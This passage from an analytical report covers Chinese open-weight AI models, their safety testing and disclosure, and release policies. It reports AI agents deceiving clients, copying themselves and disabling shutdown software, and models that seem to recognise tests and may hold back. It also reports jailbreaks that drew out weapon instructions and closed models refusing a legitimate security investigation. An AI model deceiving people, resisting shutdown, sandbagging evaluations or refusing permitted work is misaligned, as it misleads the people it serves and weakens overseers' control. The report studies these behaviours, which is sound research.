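State support has probably made publishing safer and more prestigious for the companies, but Beijing could withdraw that support. Meinhardt and colleagues thought it might quickly restrict open models in response to a serious AI incident. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, so its support for openness has limits.

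An unnamed lawyer told Nikkei Asia that China could one day use other countries' reliance on its open models as a weapon. This is hard to do with released weights, because Beijing can't take back a file already on someone else's computer. But it could stop future releases, or put pressure on foreigners who use the models through Chinese cloud services.

### Alibaba keeps its best model

Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 but kept the weights private, so customers can use it only through Alibaba's own service. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company promised to publish smaller versions soon. The flagship costs $1.50 per million tokens (word fragments) sent and $4.50 per million received, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

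The decision continued a policy that was more than a year old. Jordamøn traces it to September 2025, when Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its first major model without open weights. By April 2026 the company was saying it would publish models in "developer-friendly sizes" and sell access to the most capable ones.

The inequality above helps to explain why Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen4-Max. The model is good enough to sell on its merits. In Alibaba's own tests, it scored 75.7 percent on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, against 74.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Alibaba also needs the revenue, since it wants its cloud business to earn $100 billion within five years and has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure. If it published the weights, another cloud company could offer the same model on its own servers for less.

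But being near the frontier can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.5 percent in the same comparison, almost the same as Qwen4-Max, and Moonshot published it. The most likely reason the two companies chose differently is that Alibaba has a huge cloud business and Moonshot doesn't. Alibaba can sell access to a closed model running on its own machines, and it aims to have 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032.

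Stock market listings may add to the pressure, since shareholders want revenue, but the evidence for this is weaker. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, recently filed to list in Hong Kong, but Alibaba was already listed when it was publishing its best models. Z.ai was planning to list in December 2025 and still published GLM-5.3 the following August.

Safety doesn't explain Alibaba's original decision to withhold its flagships either. The company added security measures to Qwen4-Max after a series of incidents raised concerns about open-weight models, but by then it had been withholding its flagships for over a year. The motive may not matter much to the rest of the world, because a model that Alibaba keeps private for profit stays under its control just as well as one it keeps private out of caution, at least until the company's interests change.

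### What publication changes

When a developer runs a model itself, it can see what people ask for. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the same people had run a Kimi model on their own computers, Moonshot would have had no way of knowing.

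Developers also cannot take back a model once they have published it, and a licence gives them only weak control over how people use it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its models. People in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and they sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting the model.

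The size of the largest models offers some protection. According to IT之家's article *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. That is far too much for a home computer, so a lone amateur would have to rent servers or pay a hosting company, which might notice abuse and close the account. A state or a well-funded criminal group could buy the hardware.

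Some Chinese developers have tried to leave dangerous skills out of their models because other safeguards may not survive publication. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. It therefore failed twice as often, but still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

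Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the scores it released are consistent with that. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 74.7 percent on ExploitBench, well below the 91.0 of Claude Opus 5.5 and the 100 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached only 54.4, so if Moonshot's figures are right, anyone with enough hardware could now download a considerably better hacking model than before. Attackers who can't get past the safeguards on closed models are limited to open ones, and Moonshot's aim doesn't rule out releasing a more capable open model.

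DeepSeek has considered keeping some of its models closed for safety reasons. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy on when it would withhold weights, but the policy had disappeared from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

### What defenders gain

Defenders can also benefit from a model that nobody supervises. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse and contain the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Leading closed models had refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack.

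Such refusals are hard to avoid, because an investigator and an attacker may ask a model almost the same questions. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that open weights let the entire cybersecurity industry adapt models to its needs. He thinks this gives defenders a bigger advantage than they would have if only a few companies held the best models.

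Still, this was one incident at a company with unusually skilled staff, and publishing the weights isn't the only way to help a company in that position. A closed developer could give trusted investigators a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. That works only if the investigators have access before the emergency starts. The developer also decides whom to trust, which could be awkward if the attack came from its own model.

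The incident came while Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley, and that technology companies responded with an open letter urging the government not to restrict open models. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, led an initial group of 25 signatories. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* reports that Google and OpenAI joined later, and the number of signatories grew to more than 70.

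The companies accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and repair flaws in a model they can inspect. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who wants to run one, whoever made it.

### Do attackers or defenders benefit more?

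Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

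Amodei disagreed with the signatories about who gains from broad access. He thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to benefit more, and biology worried him most. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models, so it too stands to gain if customers distrust open ones, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

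Some security researchers also expect attackers to adapt faster. Jim Nightingale of Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, got past the safeguards of an older Kimi model. He told Moonshot, which had not replied when CBS News reported the case. Nightingale points out that an attacker has to find only one way in, while safeguards must work against every approach. This is also true of closed models, but their developers can repair a weakness for all users at once after someone finds it.

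One critic of Amodei's position, the programmer who blogs as antirez, considers open weights the mildest of the serious AI risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company, while its staff are testing a new model that is more powerful than they realise. The break-in at Hugging Face supports him on this point. But he is talking mainly about loss of control, and his argument doesn't show that published models are any less useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

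Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives another reason for calm. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, so if closed models turn out to be safe and open ones dangerous, the world would have about six months to prepare with the closed models' help. As with the capability lag, that time would help much more against software flaws than against biological weapons. The argument also depends on the lead lasting.

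The evidence so far therefore supports each side on a different subject. Open models have already helped defenders in cybersecurity, though attackers have access to the same models. Biology has no comparable record, and Amodei's reasons for expecting attackers to have the advantage there are strong. A sensible policy could let companies publish models that are good at hacking but not models that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. This would require testing models for biological risks before release.

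### Is this a Chinese problem?

Chinese companies adopted an existing practice when they began publishing their models. Many of them started from Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, as they hurried to catch up with ChatGPT. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, nearly six years earlier. Meinhardt and colleagues think that competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers probably did much to make Americans more willing to accept the risks of publishing models.

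The most useful comparison between countries comes from early December 2025. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines ten standard tests.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Published | Chatbot Arena | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai, China | September 2025 | 1442 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November 2025 | 1438 | 66 |
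| Large 3 | Mistral, France | December 2025 | 1429 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 1368 | 59 |

On Chatbot Arena, 22 Chinese models ranked above OpenAI's, and no model from Meta or Nvidia reached the top 25. The differences were modest, however. GLM-4.6 led gpt-oss-120b by 74 points, which means voters would prefer it about 60 percent of the time. They would prefer it to Mistral's Large 3 only about 52 percent of the time.

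The results are different on the Intelligence Index, where OpenAI's model beat all but three of the Chinese models that had a score, and Mistral's did worse than every one of them. Neither measure tests dangerous capabilities, so neither shows which model would have been most useful to an attacker. But if every Chinese company had stopped publishing in late 2025, people could still have downloaded a strong model from France or the United States.

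Western companies published several more models in 2026. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer and Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in November, the same week that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

As of early November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best claim to being the most capable open-weight model in the world. It ranked first among open models, but only 13th overall, on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they complete long tasks for real users. Mistral's Large 4 was so new that its place was harder to judge, and models might rank differently on hacking or biology than on office work and programming.

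Western companies that publish weights haven't always been careful either. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Mistral had published a policy on filtering users' inputs but no tests of dangerous capabilities. Companies had no common standard for deciding which models were too dangerous to publish, so one developer could release a model that another would have kept private.

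Chinese companies bear more of the responsibility at the moment because they publish the strongest models and so many of them. If they stopped, the best new open model would probably be somewhat weaker, and attackers would wait longer for the next improvement. Attackers would still have every model already public, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

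## What safety testing do Chinese developers do and disclose?

Chinese developers publish safety results for very few of their models, and almost nothing on whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. They probably test more than they publish, but outsiders can't tell how much more. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for open-weight models, because a company that finds a danger after release can't take the model back.

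### 31 releases out of 857

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and another start-up, StepFun. The Indian Express reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6 percent). Only nine models (1.1 percent) had a result available at or before launch.

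SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. That leaves 13 that fit neither group, and the newspaper doesn't explain them. The companies may have published something about safety that didn't meet the firm's definition, but this is a guess.

The definition required a disclosure to be a specific finding about a named model, so a general statement that a company had trained a model to be safe didn't count. But the finding could concern toxic language, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore get credit for a test unrelated to catastrophic risk.

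Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the 857 releases included 116 research models and 741 meant for products, and that SemiAnalysis didn't extend a flagship model's result to its smaller versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly, published all the results and released eight smaller versions on the same day would therefore have a disclosure rate of 11 percent. Companies also name and number their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the rates to rank them.

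The 3.6 percent figure therefore probably makes disclosure look worse than it is for the models that matter most. More worryingly, SemiAnalysis found in the same review that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. That finding doesn't depend on how smaller versions are counted.

SemiAnalysis did not do the same count for American companies, so its figures can't show how much more those companies disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but they also release small and specialised versions, so their disclosure rate under the same rules might be lower than people expect.

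### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares countries. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

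The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to testing. It covers what companies have done for their current flagship models, including dangerous-capability tests, trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and outside testing before release. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
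|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
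| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is about twice the gap between those averages, and the panel graded at least one American developer below Z.ai and Alibaba.

Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher overall than xAI mostly because of their grades for current harms, which cover areas such as benchmark performance, privacy and watermarks. All three Chinese companies failed in risk assessment, while xAI narrowly passed. The overall grades therefore make the Chinese companies look somewhat better on catastrophic risk than they are.

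The scores are only rough measures. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. A difference as small as that between 0.88 and 0.87 is not meaningful. Z.ai was also the only Chinese company to return the survey, so the panel had to grade Alibaba and DeepSeek on public material and could not easily tell undisclosed testing from no testing.

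Two of the indicators are also awkward because they give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A developer could reasonably reject the statement and still test its models well. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and neither belongs to risk assessment, where the Chinese companies did worst.

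It is harder to judge whether the index favours Western ways of working. Several indicators cover practices that American companies adopted early, such as whistleblowing policies and published safety frameworks. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), praised some Chinese practices that domestic rules require, including incident reporting. In the 2026 edition, reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected those rules rather than the companies' own initiative. The institute called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of very advanced AI.

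### Not published or not done?

DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any pre-release safety tests. *The problem with DeepSeek*, published in the newsletter Transformer, said that skipping such tests would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that the company might have run them without publishing the results. The article said V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but warned that a company without a habit of testing wouldn't notice if a later model were dangerous.

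DeepSeek may have tested for frontier risks without publishing the results. According to Digitimes, unnamed sources told the *South China Morning Post* that the company had quietly completed an evaluation. DeepSeek didn't comment. Nobody has said publicly what the evaluation covered or when it took place, so it could have been anything from a serious programme of biological and cyber tests to a few days' work on an old model.

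A company might well keep even reassuring results private. Experts told Digitimes that Chinese authorities are alert to the dangers of AI, so companies stay discreet to avoid damaging confidence in their products. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said American companies have the opposite incentive because published risk reports help them raise money.

This affects how much one should read into silence. As an invented example, suppose half of all companies test for dangerous capabilities. If companies that test publish their results 90 percent of the time, a silent company has only about a 9 percent chance of having tested:

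P(tested, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

If companies that test publish only 10 percent of the time, the chance that a silent company tested is about 47 percent, almost the same as before considering its silence. Silence is therefore fairly strong evidence against testing in a country where testers usually publish, but much weaker evidence when the company is Chinese. It is still a problem, because outsiders can't check whether the tests were any good.

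DeepSeek published some safety results in its paper on R1, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek's online service flags suspicious conversations and sends them to another model, V3, with instructions for judging the risk. V3's assessment determines whether the service withdraws the answer. The company also tested R1 on six public sets of safety questions, which cover problems such as social bias, harmful answers and needless refusals.

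Parameter's *deepseek flags safety bypass risks in open ai models* reports that R1 and V3 scored slightly above average against models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that DeepSeek considered R1 "relatively unsafe" without an extra layer of risk control. Anyone who downloads R1's open weights gets the model without that layer, so the second result is the one that applies to them.

Others doubt that the extra layer works well even on DeepSeek's own service. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure from DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked up to three times as often on its model as on comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers at the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, then used an old jailbreak on DeepSeek's website to get instructions for making drugs, explosives and biological agents within about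 five minutes. The same jailbreak worked on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt.

DeepSeek's six sets of questions all test whether a model is willing to answer. They can show that it refuses to discuss a pathogen, but not whether its advice would help someone who got past the refusal. The *Nature* paper contains more about safety than most Chinese developers have published, but it doesn't establish whether the model could help cause a catastrophe.

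### Testing by outsiders

China has no close equivalent of the British and American government institutes that test leading models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to those institutes, was a network of existing organisations whose main job was to represent China abroad. As of June 2025, it didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

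The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, runs a safety benchmark that ChinAI's *Abandoned?* describes as the most regularly updated of three Chinese ones, with new results every quarter. At the end of 2024 CAICT tested seven language models and nine that also handle images. It doesn't disclose which company earned which score. The first version of the benchmark, from April 2024, tested for hostility to humanity and an appetite for power, both relevant to loss of control, but later updates covered much less. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

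More companies may take part if their scores are anonymous, but anonymous scores are of little use to a hospital choosing a model or a foreign government assessing whether a particular release is dangerous.

A few independent Chinese groups name the models they test. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests of how a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model was safer than earlier versions in several respects, though it sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down. Fangcun received no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its findings more independent but meant it had to use the same public service as any customer.

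Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also runs a monitoring platform. There aren't many such groups. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summarises its report for the first quarter of 2026, which found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* notes that researchers have built most testing tools around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

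Much of the best public evidence on Chinese models' dangerous capabilities therefore comes from foreigners, who can test a model closely because its developer published the weights. This is an advantage of openness, but the evidence comes late. The American government's testers released their assessment of GLM-5.3 23 days after Z.ai published the weights, and Anthropic released its own 12 days later. If either had found that the model could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, the warning would have come too late to stop the release.

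### Promises since 2024

Chinese companies have promised better testing several times. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

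In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for safety, set up teams to manage risk and be more open about their practices. More Chinese companies signed these commitments than the Seoul ones, but the Alliance's commitments set no deadline for publishing a framework.

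A year later, neither promise had produced much. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that in December 2025, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud lacked a public safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found the same in its evidence up to June 2026. It also told Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have frameworks, but the institute says all four have weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approach a red line.

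Research groups moved faster than the companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a general framework for managing frontier risks, and version 2.0 followed in July 2026. It sets red lines, and yellow lines that serve as early warnings that developers need stronger protection. Much of it assumes that the developer keeps control of the model, which ends once the weights are public.

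Z.ai and Concordia AI tried to fill this gap in November 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the same red and yellow lines but recommend a wider safety margin for open models. To judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, they ask developers to consider four things:

- where people will use the model
- who might misuse it
- what its capabilities would let them do
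- how well society could withstand the result

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model is more likely to cause harm than an equally capable closed one, so extra precautions should start at a lower level of capability.

They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The omission is defensible because a model can escape from a company's own computers before the company publishes it. But once thousands of people run copies of an open model, its developer cannot shut down or repair every copy after discovering a dangerous tendency. Even without waiting for an accident, it is foreseeable that this would make a response harder.

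The document is guidance for all developers of powerful open models, so it doesn't by itself commit Z.ai to withhold anything. The final version came out almost three months after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Still, Z.ai has gone further than most of its Chinese competitors by putting its name to a detailed method that outsiders can use to judge its next release.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

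On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing what it calls systemic risks. The summary had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, so it is unclear whether the policy is in force. Even so, the summary is the most specific statement yet from a leading Chinese developer about when it would keep a model's weights private.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a separate level in each area. A low level for manipulation therefore wouldn't hide a high level for cyberattacks.

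The levels depend on how capable the model is compared with others. In a given area, let c be the model's capability, o that of the strongest open-weight model and f that of the best model in the world. The requirements below are as reported by IT之家.

| Level | Capability | Before release | To publish the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | c < o | DeepSeek may offer the model as a service | Allowed |
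| L2 | o ≤ c < f | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, explicit approval | Also tests without guardrails, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | c ≥ f | Red-line analysis | Forbidden unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient safety margin below its red lines and has completed an internal record |

A red-line analysis checks whether the model could cause one of the outcomes the company considers unacceptable. In a staged release, a developer might first give the model to a few trusted users and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong.

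The tests without guardrails fix a weakness in how DeepSeek assessed R1. When a company tests a model through its own website, it also tests the filters around the model, which people who download the weights won't have. DeepSeek's new policy requires it to test candidates for open release without service-level protections. This is still a fairly mild test if the model keeps the refusals it learned in training, because attackers can remove those too. A harder test would have staff try to remove the refusals first, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

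### A moving threshold

The policy's main flaw is that its first two thresholds depend on what other companies have released. Scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, illustrate the problem, though DeepSeek may not use that test to assign levels. In October 2026 the best published score for an open model was the 54.4 percent that Z.ai claimed for GLM-5.3. A new DeepSeek model that scored 70 percent would have been at L2 and needed a red-line analysis and approval. In early November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 74.7 percent. The same DeepSeek model would now be at L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without either step, even though it would be just as good at hacking.

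This rests on the sensible idea of marginal risk, which is that a model weaker than one already available adds little risk. The argument is strong when the two models have the same price, size and safeguards.

Models differ in cost as well as capability. In the British government's tests, attacks with DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost a small fraction of what they cost with GLM-5.2. A DeepSeek model slightly weaker than its strongest open rival would be at L1 under the policy, but it could still add quite a lot of risk by making attacks cheap enough to repeat many times.

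The threshold can also only rise, because each powerful open release raises it for everyone and nobody can withdraw the weights. If every developer adopted the same rule, the least careful one would in effect decide how capable a model the others could publish without an analysis. If a competitor released a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, DeepSeek could then publish any weaker model without checking whether it could also help a novice make one.

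A threshold based on harm would avoid this. DeepSeek could decide, for example, not to publish any model that substantially improves a novice's chances of making a dangerous virus, whatever its rivals have done. Such thresholds are harder to measure, because trials with real people take time and experts disagree about what counts as a substantial improvement. Comparing two models on a benchmark is much quicker, which may be why DeepSeek chose it. The red-line analysis at L2 and L3 seems to assess harm directly, so the simplest fix would be to require one at L1 as well.

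DeepSeek also appears to check its own work. IT之家 describes the approval at L2 and the record at L3 but mentions no outside reviewer, and TechNode mentions none either. The people who decide whether the safety margin is sufficient may therefore be colleagues of those who want to launch the model. Neither outlet gives a figure for that margin. American companies have related problems. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisers, and found that American frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds or independent audits.

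Even an honest internal test can give the wrong result. Geo News reports that when Fangcun examined a DeepSeek model, the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. If a model holds back during a capability test, DeepSeek could place it at L1 when it belongs at L2. An outside tester might also be misled, but two teams using different methods would be more likely to notice.

### What companies did before recent releases

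By November 2026, some Chinese companies had begun to weaken their models' hacking skills. Moonshot has given the most detail about how it did this, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Leaving hacking material out of the training should last longer than a trained refusal, because a user can't unlock a skill that the model never learned. But a skilled team could restore the ability through further training, which is how Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 so much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. A state hacking group with enough computing power could try something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though an ordinary criminal probably couldn't.

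Z.ai instead kept GLM-5.3's hacking capabilities and planned to give selected security partners early access. Giving defenders a head start is a good idea, but the company published the weights only 11 days after announcing the model, so it can't have helped many of them.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published scores for one dangerous capability, hacking, but presented them as a selling point. A company that advertises hacking skills has a good reason to measure them carefully, but this doesn't extend to testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon, since no legitimate customer would pay for that. This may partly explain why cyber results are so much easier to find than biological ones.

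Tencent's position is less clear. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has publicly warned about hacking and biology, which suggests that at least part of the company takes the danger seriously, but a warning does not replace test results.

### Fear of regulation or fear of harm?

The companies' motives affect how far their precautions go. A developer that mainly fears regulators will concentrate on the risks regulators watch and is less likely than one that fears harm to look for dangers nobody has asked about.

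Most of the evidence suggests that regulation shapes how Chinese developers approach safety testing. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Several people at the conference also blamed American chip restrictions for limited testing, saying they leave companies with less computing power for it. That may be true of tests that need a lot of computing power, but it doesn't explain why companies don't publish the results they have.

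China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. SemiAnalysis found that the rules don't require developers to assess or publish risks based on a model's capabilities. Companies that only want to comply therefore have little reason to run the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk.

The developers may, however, be preparing for stricter rules. 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting, says officials worry about hackers, fraudsters and terrorists using open models inside China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects Beijing would never allow unrestricted public access to a model that really had dangerous cyber or biological abilities. A company whose business depends on publishing weights would want to avoid provoking such a ban. Moonshot's cuts came weeks after China proposed export controls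 on some AI hacking tools. That timing fits this explanation, but the cuts and the proposal could also both be reactions to GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek may have written its policy partly with European regulators in mind. The policy names almost the same four areas as the EU's 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, whose severe dangers EU law calls "systemic risk". DeepSeek could also have taken the list from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, whose red lines cover similar areas.

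There are some signs that Chinese developers are concerned about harm itself, not only about complying with the law. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that a researcher who trains AI agents at a Chinese company said the team took some of its cues on safety from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. No Chinese regulation requires that. Z.ai's work on open-weight risks also went beyond its legal duties, though it may help the company's reputation abroad.

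The risks that developers choose to reduce are probably the best clue to their motives. The known cuts to models' abilities before release are all to hacking skills, which had recently caused public incidents and drawn complaints from Washington. A company worried mainly about mass death would probably start with biology, where defenders need much longer to respond. But if Yao is right that dangerous hacking skills will arrive before dangerous biological ones, a company worried about harm might also start with hacking. Concern about harm would be a more convincing explanation if Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai published biological tests, particularly before releasing the weights.

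## Have Chinese AI systems acted against their operators' intentions?

Chinese AI systems have lied, hidden failures, got round restrictions and interfered with their own shutdown. Most of these incidents happened in experiments, but two come from companies' own training systems. Nobody has reported a case in which people lost the ability to stop the system, so none of these incidents counts as loss of control.

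The broadest survey is a Reuters review of 29 September 2026, which appeared in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reporters examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry. They identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against the limits of their environment. They found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

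The 20 cases are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because Reuters was looking for cases and researchers had designed many of the experiments to provoke failures. Developers outside China had built some of the agents on Chinese models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that these were the same warning signs American labs were seeing, "in less capable systems". He didn't think the Chinese cases were particularly dangerous yet.

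### Lying to win a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent received the client's requirements and a private description of what its company could do, and its only goal was to win. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the client, compared the bids with the private descriptions and counted the false claims. After a session, the agents reviewed it, rewrote their own instructions and bid again. The table covers the runs in which nobody had given the agents permission to deceive.

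| Model | Country | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | China | 88%, 94% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | China | 84%, 92% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | China | 88%, 92% | 44%, 56% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 94%, 98% | 64%, 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 90%, 96% | 54%, 70% |
| Grok 4 | United States | 86%, 90% | 36%, 48% |

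Before the revision, the American models made false claims in 90 percent of sessions on average and the Chinese models in 87 percent. With only 50 scenarios, that difference could easily be due to chance. Reuters reported that deception by the Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the revision, which matches the increase in the share of turns with false claims. The share of sessions with false claims rose by only 4 to 8 points because it was already close to the maximum.

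The agents also won far more often after the revision, with Qwen's win rate rising from 8 to 44 percent. Ying and colleagues think the agents learned that deception works, though the agents may also have become better at selling honestly.

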